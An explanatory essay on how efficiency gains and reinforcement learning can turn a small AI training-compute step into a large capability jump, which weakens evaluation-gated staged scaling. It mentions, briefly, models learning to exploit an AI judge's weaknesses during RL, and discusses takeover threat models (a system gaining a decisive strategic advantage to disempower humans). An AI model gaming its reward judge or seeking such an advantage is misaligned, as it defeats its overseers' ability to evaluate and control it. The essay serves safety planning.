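# Algorithmic breakthroughs that turn a small AI scaling step into a large capability jump

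## Staged scaling and its assumption about compute

In staged scaling, an AI developer trains a model somewhat more capable than its last one, evaluates it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and takes the next step only if the results are acceptable. Developers often measure these steps in computing power, in which case the approach depends on a small increase in computing power bringing only a small increase in capability. With a more efficient algorithm or a new kind of training, the same small increase can bring a much larger gain, and the developer may then have a model far more capable than the one it had prepared for.

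### Training, loss and compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer passes an enormous amount of text through the model, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

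Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Identifying the next token takes about 16 bits of information for a model that has learnt nothing about language, about 11 bits for one that has learnt only how common each token is, and fewer still for one that also uses the preceding text. Formally, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, or report its exponential, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, treats this number as the key to the whole field. In his view, the other training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

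The most important of those other methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. One variant, RL for reasoning, rewards correct answers reached through long written reasoning. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of RL because it describes the raw model before RL begins.

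Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, by the estimate of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in that study, would need about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train on 23 billion tokens. The team trained a wide range of models up to that size and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

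L(C) = (C<sub>c</sub> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute (provided the developer divides it well between model size and data), and C<sub>c</sub> is a constant fitted to the measurements. Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 11%, whatever the starting point. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Later researchers usually add a constant term, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, because some of the unpredictability of natural text will remain however large the model is.

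This regularity gave developers a planning tool, but it is narrower than it may seem. Why the loss follows a power law remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The fitted numbers are also specific to one network design, the Transformer, trained on one collection of web text. And the formula relates compute to loss, whereas safety depends on what a model can do, which is less closely tied to loss than loss is to compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the correlation between loss and practical capability as reasonably good, with occasional abilities that nobody had predicted. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate directly which benchmark scores the better models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute. They also measure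 how stable that relation is over time instead of assuming that it is.

### The loop and what it needs

In outline, staged scaling is a loop of five steps.

1. The developer chooses a limit for the next model, for example twice the training compute of the last one or a certain fall in loss.
2. It trains the model up to that limit, with checks along the way. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed that automatic checks should come at ever shorter intervals as the model approaches the performance of the previous best one, and that training should stop if they show a discontinuity.
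3. It evaluates the result. Loss is cheap to test. Benchmarks of practical ability take more work, as do tests for dangerous traits such as hacking, deception or the ability to survive and spread outside the developer's control.
4. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer fixes it or stops. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a strategy for this step: even without a general solution to alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend), a company can give priority to catching misaligned models and correcting course.
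5. It continues to the next limit once its understanding has caught up.

Pachocki has proposed a version of the loop for the whole industry. Developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that a simple limit on perplexity would be good but other pacing proposals would be better. One weakness they list, which Pachocki had already named, is that such a limit does not account for advances outside pretraining.

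That weakness concerns the first assumption of staged scaling, that capability grows smoothly with whatever quantity the developer increases at each step. Every candidate for that quantity has a gap. Compute is the easiest to count and plan, and lawmakers have relied on it. Under the EU AI Act, as Caputo describes, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. But a count of operations doesn't measure how well the developer uses them. For this reason, a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers perplexity to compute alone, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss reflects gains from a more efficient pretraining method, but not from RL. A benchmark score can reflect both, but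 only after the developer has trained the model, which is too late to choose the size of the step.

Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, and he thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's loss figures from 2026 show the opposite. His objection to compute thresholds still holds, because it requires only that capability can also come from sources other than larger pretraining runs.

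The second assumption is that evaluation comes before serious exposure, which can begin well before public release, for instance when a company's own staff start using a new model (internal deployment). The third is that lessons hold from one stage to the next, so that a safeguard or fix that worked on one model will also work on its successor. Smaller steps make this more plausible but do not guarantee it.

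### The first critical try

The case for scaling in stages is largely a response to an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI system operates at a level where a failure of alignment would kill everyone. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, and Yudkowsky grants that developers can learn all sorts of things this way from weaker systems. But if alignment fails at the critical level, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Whatever makes that system safe must therefore come from work on weaker systems and still hold in conditions where nobody could test it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later put this gap between "before" and "after" at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

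The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses the argument in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that having only one chance is not always alarming. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but people take it calmly because poison is so unlikely. For AI, he places the critical point where a system, or several acting together, gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tried. Before that point, people are safe because the system could not succeed. After it, they are safe only if the system does not choose to try, and they will not necessarily know that they have passed it. People do sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which succeeded because engineers had practised in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith thinks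 a core part of the worry is that AI may not allow this kind of practice.

Staged scaling is an attempt to make each model only slightly more capable than the one before. If it succeeds, the first system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe will closely resemble the last one that could not, and developers will have encountered most of their mistakes while those were still survivable. Every step has to be small because nobody knows which one will cross that threshold.

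Yudkowsky does not accept that this is enough. He argues that some problems will not appear in weaker systems, or will return after a first patch has suppressed them. He also argues that a model with a real opportunity to overpower its developers faces a choice that no earlier model had, however similar it is in other respects. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, expects instead that progress will be continuous and that failures will become visible, and grow, long before they are fatal. A large jump is bad news on either view. Barak's optimism relies on many intermediate points between today's failures and a fatal one, and a jump removes some of them. For Yudkowsky, a fast gain in capability may break many of the conditions that alignment depended on at about the same time, so developers face all at once the problems they had hoped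 to meet one by one.

### What counts as a jump

Two OpenAI models show how the first assumption can fail. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL. A developer that measured its scaling steps by pretraining loss alone would have recorded almost no step between the two. New algorithms can have a similar effect within pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes better software as a larger "effective compute" budget, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The gain can come even faster if the developer has an overhang, meaning compute or methods it has not yet used.

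Every new model is better than its predecessor at something, so "jump" needs a measurable definition. A capability jump is a gain between successive models well above what the planned scaling step and the recent trend implied. To compare the gain with the planned step, the developer has to write down the score it expects before training and check it against the result afterwards. Without that forecast, people may disagree in hindsight about whether the gain exceeded expectations.

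The trend is harder to pin down because it changes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Progress in pretraining loss has sped up even more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A new model that lowered it by 0.05 would represent more than two years of progress at the older rate but only about four months at the newer one. A report of a jump should therefore say which period was used to calculate the trend. It also matters whether one model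 is clearly ahead of the trend or a series of models has made the trend steeper. A steeper trend leaves less time for each round of evaluation, but developers can plan for it once they have noticed it.

To judge whether it is in danger, a developer needs a third comparison, between the new model and what its safeguards were built to handle: the range of ability its tests can measure, the behaviour its monitoring can detect, and the attacks its security can withstand. A model may match both the plan and the trend and still exceed those limits if the safeguards have not kept up. A model can also be far above the trend in some harmless skill without making any safeguard less effective. Staged scaling copes worst with a gain that exceeds both the forecast and what the safeguards can handle, because the developer then has no warning that its tests need replacing before it relies on them.

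## How an efficiency gain enlarges a planned step

From one model to the next, a developer usually changes both the amount of training compute and the method that turns the compute into a model. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the network design, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the training data, and how the compute is split between model size and data.

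### Effective compute

The efficiency multiplier, written m, measures the change of method. It is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Multiplying it by the training compute C gives the effective compute:

C<sub>eff</sub> = m × C

Suppose a developer has committed to evaluating its models each time effective compute grows fourfold. Its next run will use twice the compute of the last one, which alone would be half an evaluation step. But its researchers have found a method that is ten times more efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 10 = 20. Since each step is a fourfold increase, the run covers log<sub>4</sub>(20), or about 2.2 steps, instead of the half step the developer planned.

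Under the scaling law of Kaplan's team, the twentyfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by about 14%, compared with 3% for the planned doubling. If the multiplier holds throughout the run, the new model roughly matches its predecessor after 5% of the planned compute. It passes the first evaluation point (4×) after 20% and the second (16×) after 80%. A developer that knows the multiplier can pause at those points or plan a smaller run.

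A developer can work out C from its hardware records, but m is harder to determine because it depends on a model that nobody has trained, the one the old method would have produced with far more compute. In practice, researchers estimate m by training several smaller models with the old method, fitting a curve to their results and extrapolating.

### Multipliers that change with scale

The example assumed that the new method is ten times more efficient at every size of run. Some methods do give a constant gain, such as the Muon optimiser, which saves about 40% over the older AdamW across scales, according to work cited in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026). On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. *A Rosetta Stone for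 AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes this kind of shift in its main estimate of algorithmic progress, but allows that the slope might change instead. A scale-dependent innovation does change the slope, so its multiplier depends on the size of the run.

The formula for that multiplier follows from two scaling laws. Take the reducible loss, meaning the part of the loss above the floor set by the unpredictability of natural text. Let it be k<sub>1</sub>C<sup>−a<sub>1</sub></sup> for the old method and k<sub>2</sub>C<sup>−a<sub>2</sub></sup> for the new one. By definition, the old method needs m times the compute to reach the same loss:

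k<sub>1</sub>(mC)<sup>−a<sub>1</sub></sup> = k<sub>2</sub>C<sup>−a<sub>2</sub></sup>

Solving for m gives

m(C) = (k<sub>1</sub>/k<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/a<sub>1</sub></sup> · C<sup>a<sub>2</sub>/a<sub>1</sub> − 1</sup>

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is constant. If a<sub>2</sub> is larger than a<sub>1</sub>, the multiplier grows with compute, and even a slight difference adds up over several orders of magnitude. With a<sub>1</sub> = 0.050 and a<sub>2</sub> = 0.055, the multiplier is proportional to C<sup>0.1</sup>, so it rises by a factor of about 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute. A gain of 2× measured at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP becomes about 5× at 10<sup>26</sup>. The gain disappears at about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and below that the new method is worse than the old one.

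In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several innovations on small language models of two sizes. The changes they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Those they expected to help only at large scale made the smaller models worse, but matched the baseline as model size increased.

Chen and colleagues directly measured a change in the scaling exponent. Their most effective method begins training with a shallow network and adds layers partway through. They fitted a separate scaling law to each network design, then calculated a multiplier by dividing the compute the standard design needs to reach a given loss by the compute the new design needs. The multiplier was 1.55× at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 1.8× at 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and they project 2.7× at 10<sup>25</sup>. To check the fit, they trained a model with eight times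 more compute than any run included in it, and the loss matched the predicted curve. This supports their extrapolation method, though 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. They add that improvements with a constant multiplier are more common than improvements to the exponent.

Scale dependence also complicates any rule written in terms of effective compute. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has already adopted the method with exponent 0.055 and now quadruples its compute. Its effective compute grows by 4× measured against that method but by about 4.6× measured against the older one, although only the size of the run has changed. The rule needs a fixed reference method, and two companies with different references can report different steps for the same training run.

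The size of the jump also depends on when researchers find the method. If they find a scale-dependent method when training runs are small, the benefit arrives gradually as compute grows, whereas if they find it later, they get most of the benefit at once. In the numerical example, a developer that finds the method when its runs are at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP gains 2× immediately and the rest over years, while one that finds it at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gains 5× in its next model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point with a hypothetical algorithm that would give 3× if discovered today and 100× if discovered later.

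### Where past gains came from

In the best-known estimate of progress in pretraining methods, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that figure to particular innovations. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. For example, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gave 1.17×. All the gains of this kind together came to less than 10×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

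The team then trained families of models at different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with compute. One family used a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel. Another used a "retro" Transformer with four later refinements removed. A third used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before 2017, which reads a passage one token at a time. The modern and retro Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the refinements multiply efficiency by a nearly constant factor. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. By the formula above, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, that advantage was 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower one.

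The other scale-dependent change was in how developers split compute between model size and training data, not in the network's design. The 2020 scaling study by Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they were to make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each. The earlier split wasted little compute in small runs but increasingly more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice. For many models, nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

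The team extrapolated its results to a typical large training run of 2023 (1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) and found efficiency gains of 352× from replacing the LSTM with the early Transformer, 3.7× from correcting the split between model size and data, and 2.6× from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, the team calculated each one's share using logarithms. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000×, which other writers still quote.

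The totals are sensitive to the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. In each case, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. The analysis may even understate scale dependence, because Gundlach and colleagues counted the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found larger gains from this design, 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 20× at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and both gains were still growing.

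The results so far concern models. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text typical of that year. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because differences in the training texts would have made loss an unfair measure. At the largest size, six years of better data gave a 12.0× efficiency gain, and six years of better models gave 3.7×. The two kinds of gain were largely independent. The typical 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out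 the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han warn against reading this as proof that model research hardly mattered. Many model innovations kept very large runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP doesn't measure. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most. A large model has room to learn from mediocre text, and a developer that filters too strictly has to repeat the same data many times. If they are right, the multiplier for data shrinks with scale while the Transformer's grows, and the ratio they measured could be quite different at the frontier. Their result does establish that a developer can get a large gain from a new dataset without changing its network design, so a safety team that watches only for new architectures would miss the gain.

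### Why yearly estimates disagree

Knowing how fast m usually grows in a year would help a developer plan, but published estimates differ widely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the benchmark scores and training compute of 809 models and found that progress shared by all developers amounted to 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects many of the existing estimates and gives a figure of about 10× a year once later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table compares these estimates with the two experimental studies, with totals spread evenly over the years they cover.

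| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data of 2019 and 2025, at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | about 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods of 2012 and 2023, at 2023 levels of compute | about 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Benchmark scores of released models, progress common to all developers | about 3.5× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute needed for equivalent performance, from an earlier study | 2× to 6× |
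| Epoch AI | One author's best guess for pretraining and later training together | about 10× |

Part of the disagreement comes from sparse data. Most estimates rely on models that companies happened to release, often with undisclosed training compute, and a trend for one level of capability may depend on a handful of them. The Epoch AI essay mentions one such trend that implied progress of 30,000× a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate that efficiency also varies between developers, by a factor of up to 61 for smaller models. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. An estimate of progress can therefore depend as much on which models it includes as on when they were released.

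The estimates also measure different things. Many track how much compute it takes to match a result that a larger model has already achieved. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, greatly reduces that amount. DistilBERT, an early example described in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it doesn't let the leading developer reach a new level of capability with the compute it already has. Fast catch-up matters for the spread of dangerous abilities but is much less useful for predicting the next step at the frontier.

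Mertens and colleagues find that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50. At the top of the same benchmark, however, compute explained 80–90% of performance. This is weak evidence that staged scaling by compute alone captures most of a frontier step. The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, which was well behind GPT-4, released a few months earlier, so it exaggerates how much compute the frontier added. The data also end in March 2025, too early to include most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

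The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built in the same way. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer. For this reason, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, objects to treating the growing benefit of one old invention as a series of new ones.

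The same essay suggests that company figures contain some double-counting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4× a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, its hardware utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company counts the repair as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. The essay's author admits to having no experience of training language models and can only guess whether Amodei's figure contains this error. But anyone who multiplies a compute trend by an efficiency trend has to make sure the two don't overlap.

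*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself without additional chips. It finds that sources disagree more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any other input, with estimates that differ by a factor of about ten. An industry-wide average that uncertain is of little use to a developer deciding how large a training run to approve. The developer needs to know how many times more efficient its next method will be than its last, at the size it intends to train.

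### Two ways to calculate a company's gain

A company with full access to its own data can still get two different answers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to explain why. In its example, a company trains one model in 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another in 2026 with better algorithms and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

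One calculation uses the size of the new model. The company uses the 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model's performance. If the answer is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the multiplier is 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>25</sup>), a little over 3×. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10× annual gains come from this type of calculation.

The other calculation uses the size of the old model. The company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, then estimates how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the multiplier is 2.5×.

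Both results are correct. They differ because the new algorithms are scale-dependent, and their advantage increases by about a third when compute triples. If the multiplier were constant, the two calculations would give the same result. Davidson prefers the calculation at the old size because he is asking whether AI progress could speed up while the supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody would then have the extra compute that makes the multiplier larger. He thinks the difference is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

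Staged scaling calls for calculating the efficiency gain at the new model's size, because that is the model the developer will have to control. In Davidson's example, effective compute grows tenfold, from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer that multiplied its threefold increase in compute by the 2.5× gain measured at the old size would expect only a 7.5× increase. But the developer can calculate the gain at the new size only once the new model is finished, whereas it can measure the gain at the old size beforehand. A forecast from a single test at the old size will therefore tend to be too low for the methods that gain most from scale. Testing at several sizes and fitting the new method's own curve reduces the error, provided that the curve continues as expected.

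### One idea or many

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the standard example of a sudden efficiency gain in public discussion. Sanderson and colleagues compare it with Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model with similar or slightly lower performance. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s for the full training, while Meta's model took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. The ratio of about 11 is not a clean measure of the efficiency gain, because the chips and training data differed, some observers doubted DeepSeek's figures, and chip-hours are not the same as operations.

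*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes the result to DeepSeek's combination of a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory (attention is the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another), and mixed-precision training. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, which lets a chip perform more operations per hour but doesn't reduce how many the model needs. It therefore improves the ratio of chip-hours but not the multiplier as defined here.

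A more recent and larger claim comes from Magic, a company that wants to automate software engineering and AI research. Its *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported that the company had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an openly available model, with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. Magic measured this itself, by comparing how well the models predict held-out text. The multiplier was 21× on mathematics papers, 48× on private code and 127× on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Magic chose its data to favor coding and AI research over subjects such as local news, so part of the gain reflects a choice of what the model should be good at.

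The comparison is also with open models, and the leading closed models were not available to test. Magic estimates that newer models from Moonshot and Meta were already 2.5 and 3.3 times more efficient than Kimi K2, one of the baselines. So 50× is a poor guide to how much a frontier developer could gain by adopting Magic's methods. It is better evidence of how much two competent developers can differ in efficiency at the same time. For a company using the less efficient recipe, switching to the better one would be a very large step with no increase in compute.

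Magic credits its result to "tens of changes" to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, and says it had begun with a few big bets. Josephson quotes a similar description from Amodei, who says leading companies find many multipliers of around 1.2×, some of around 2×, and very occasionally one of around 10×. In the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, by contrast, one invention, the Transformer, accounts for most of the efficiency gain. The two accounts are compatible, because the Transformer's share became so large through years of increases in compute after developers adopted it. Between one model and the next, the documented gains of 10× or more have come from combinations of changes.

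The combined gain from several refinements is hard to predict from their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate effects of the four refinements that distinguish the modern Transformer from the retro one and expected a gain of 3.55×, but they measured only 1.33×. When components suit one another, swapping out one loses more than they contribute as a group. A developer that multiplies the results of separate tests may therefore overestimate its next step, while one that tests a scale-dependent method only in small runs may underestimate it. To avoid both errors, a developer has to test the whole recipe together at more than one size.

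How often a developer trains a new model also affects whether a bundle of improvements becomes a jump. Thirteen improvements of 1.2× would give more than 10× if they multiplied fully. A company that introduced them one at a time in thirteen successive models could evaluate each small gain separately. But large training runs are expensive and infrequent, so companies collect improvements between runs and put them all into the next one. At the Epoch AI essay's rate of 10× a year, a developer that trains a new model every six months would gain about 3× each time, and one that trains every year would gain 10× at once.

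## How reinforcement learning adds capability that pretraining measures miss

Pretraining loss reflects efficiency gains in pretraining, but since late 2024, RL for reasoning has on several occasions made models far more capable with almost no change in that loss.

### How the training works

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, but disclosed little of its method. DeepSeek published a much fuller description of its own method a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 that had only gone through pretraining, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO repeats the following cycle.

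1. The model receives a question with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and writes 16 separate attempts. A short instruction asks for the reasoning first and the answer afterwards.
2. A program checks each attempt. A mathematical answer must match the known result, and code must pass its tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that separate the reasoning from the answer in the required format.
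3. The program compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt *i* earned the reward r<sub>i</sub>, its "advantage" is A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the 16 attempts.
4. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.
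5. The cycle starts again with new questions. Each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

The third step determines which questions the model can learn from. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7. If only one is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, so the question has no effect. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts therefore learns nothing from about 92% of its groups of 16 attempts. When its success rate reaches 5%, that share falls to 44%, and learning speeds up.

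This may be why RL can produce sudden gains on individual tasks. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, discussed the effect in Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language summary by the journalist 张, he said a model may go from passing a task 0.5% of the time to 90% of the time, while the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. A smooth benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that a particular dangerous skill will also develop smoothly.

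DeepSeek's team gave R1-Zero no worked examples of good reasoning, but during training its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply, usually where it reconsidered a step. The team rewarded only the result and the format, so these habits presumably spread because attempts with them were more often correct.

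### Longer reasoning as a second lever

A language model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer answer lets it use more computation on the problem. It also lets the model try an approach and abandon it. Before RL for reasoning, models made poor use of the extra tokens. Developers of reasoning models can now improve results with more RL during training or with more reasoning tokens each time someone uses the model.

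OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. One chart shows the effect of more RL training, and the other shows the effect of more reasoning at the time of use (both appear in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the charts, but Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* calculates that each covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while more reasoning raised it from about 20% to 80%.

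Ord also estimates that RL somewhat improved the first reasoning models even when the length of their reasoning stayed fixed, but that most of the gain came from their ability to make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer. Training is a one-time cost, but the developer or its customers have to pay for the longer reasoning every time the model is used.

Late in the DeepSeek run, after step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and this change alone made both accuracy and the typical length of an answer jump. The finished model also improved on AIME, from 77.9% to 86.7%, when it answered each question 16 times and a program took the most common answer.

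A model's capability depends on how much reasoning it does, so a developer that evaluates each model before taking the next scaling step can't assign it a single level of capability. Ord finds that scores commonly rise from 20% to 80% when a model does 100 times as much reasoning, especially on benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning. A developer that tests a model with a small token budget could therefore conclude that it usually fails at a task when it would usually succeed for a user with a larger budget.

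### What DeepSeek's RL stage cost

DeepSeek-V3-Base answered 15.6% of the 2024 AIME questions correctly on a single attempt. R1-Zero, the same model after reinforcement learning, answered 77.9%. It also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level science questions.

The settings that Guo and colleagues published imply an upper limit on the number of operations in the RL run. The run produced about 5.3 million attempts. If every attempt had reached the maximum length, the model would have written about 0.21 trillion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. Each token takes more operations in RL, because the model has to generate it before learning from it and a reference copy has to process it too. At about ten operations per parameter for each token, instead of six in pretraining, the upper limit is between 2% and 3% of pretraining's operations. The real share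 must have been lower, since many attempts ran to only hundreds or thousands of tokens. RL's share of chip time could be higher than its share of operations, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at pretraining.

So an increase in training compute of no more than 3% multiplied the AIME score by five. A developer that had agreed to evaluate its model after each doubling of compute would not have been required to test it after this increase.

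The gain varied by task. Software engineering tasks take a long time to check automatically, so the team did little RL on them, and its later model DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3. Writing has no dependable automatic check. The team avoided using a second AI model to judge reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during long RL runs.

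### Equal loss, unequal capability

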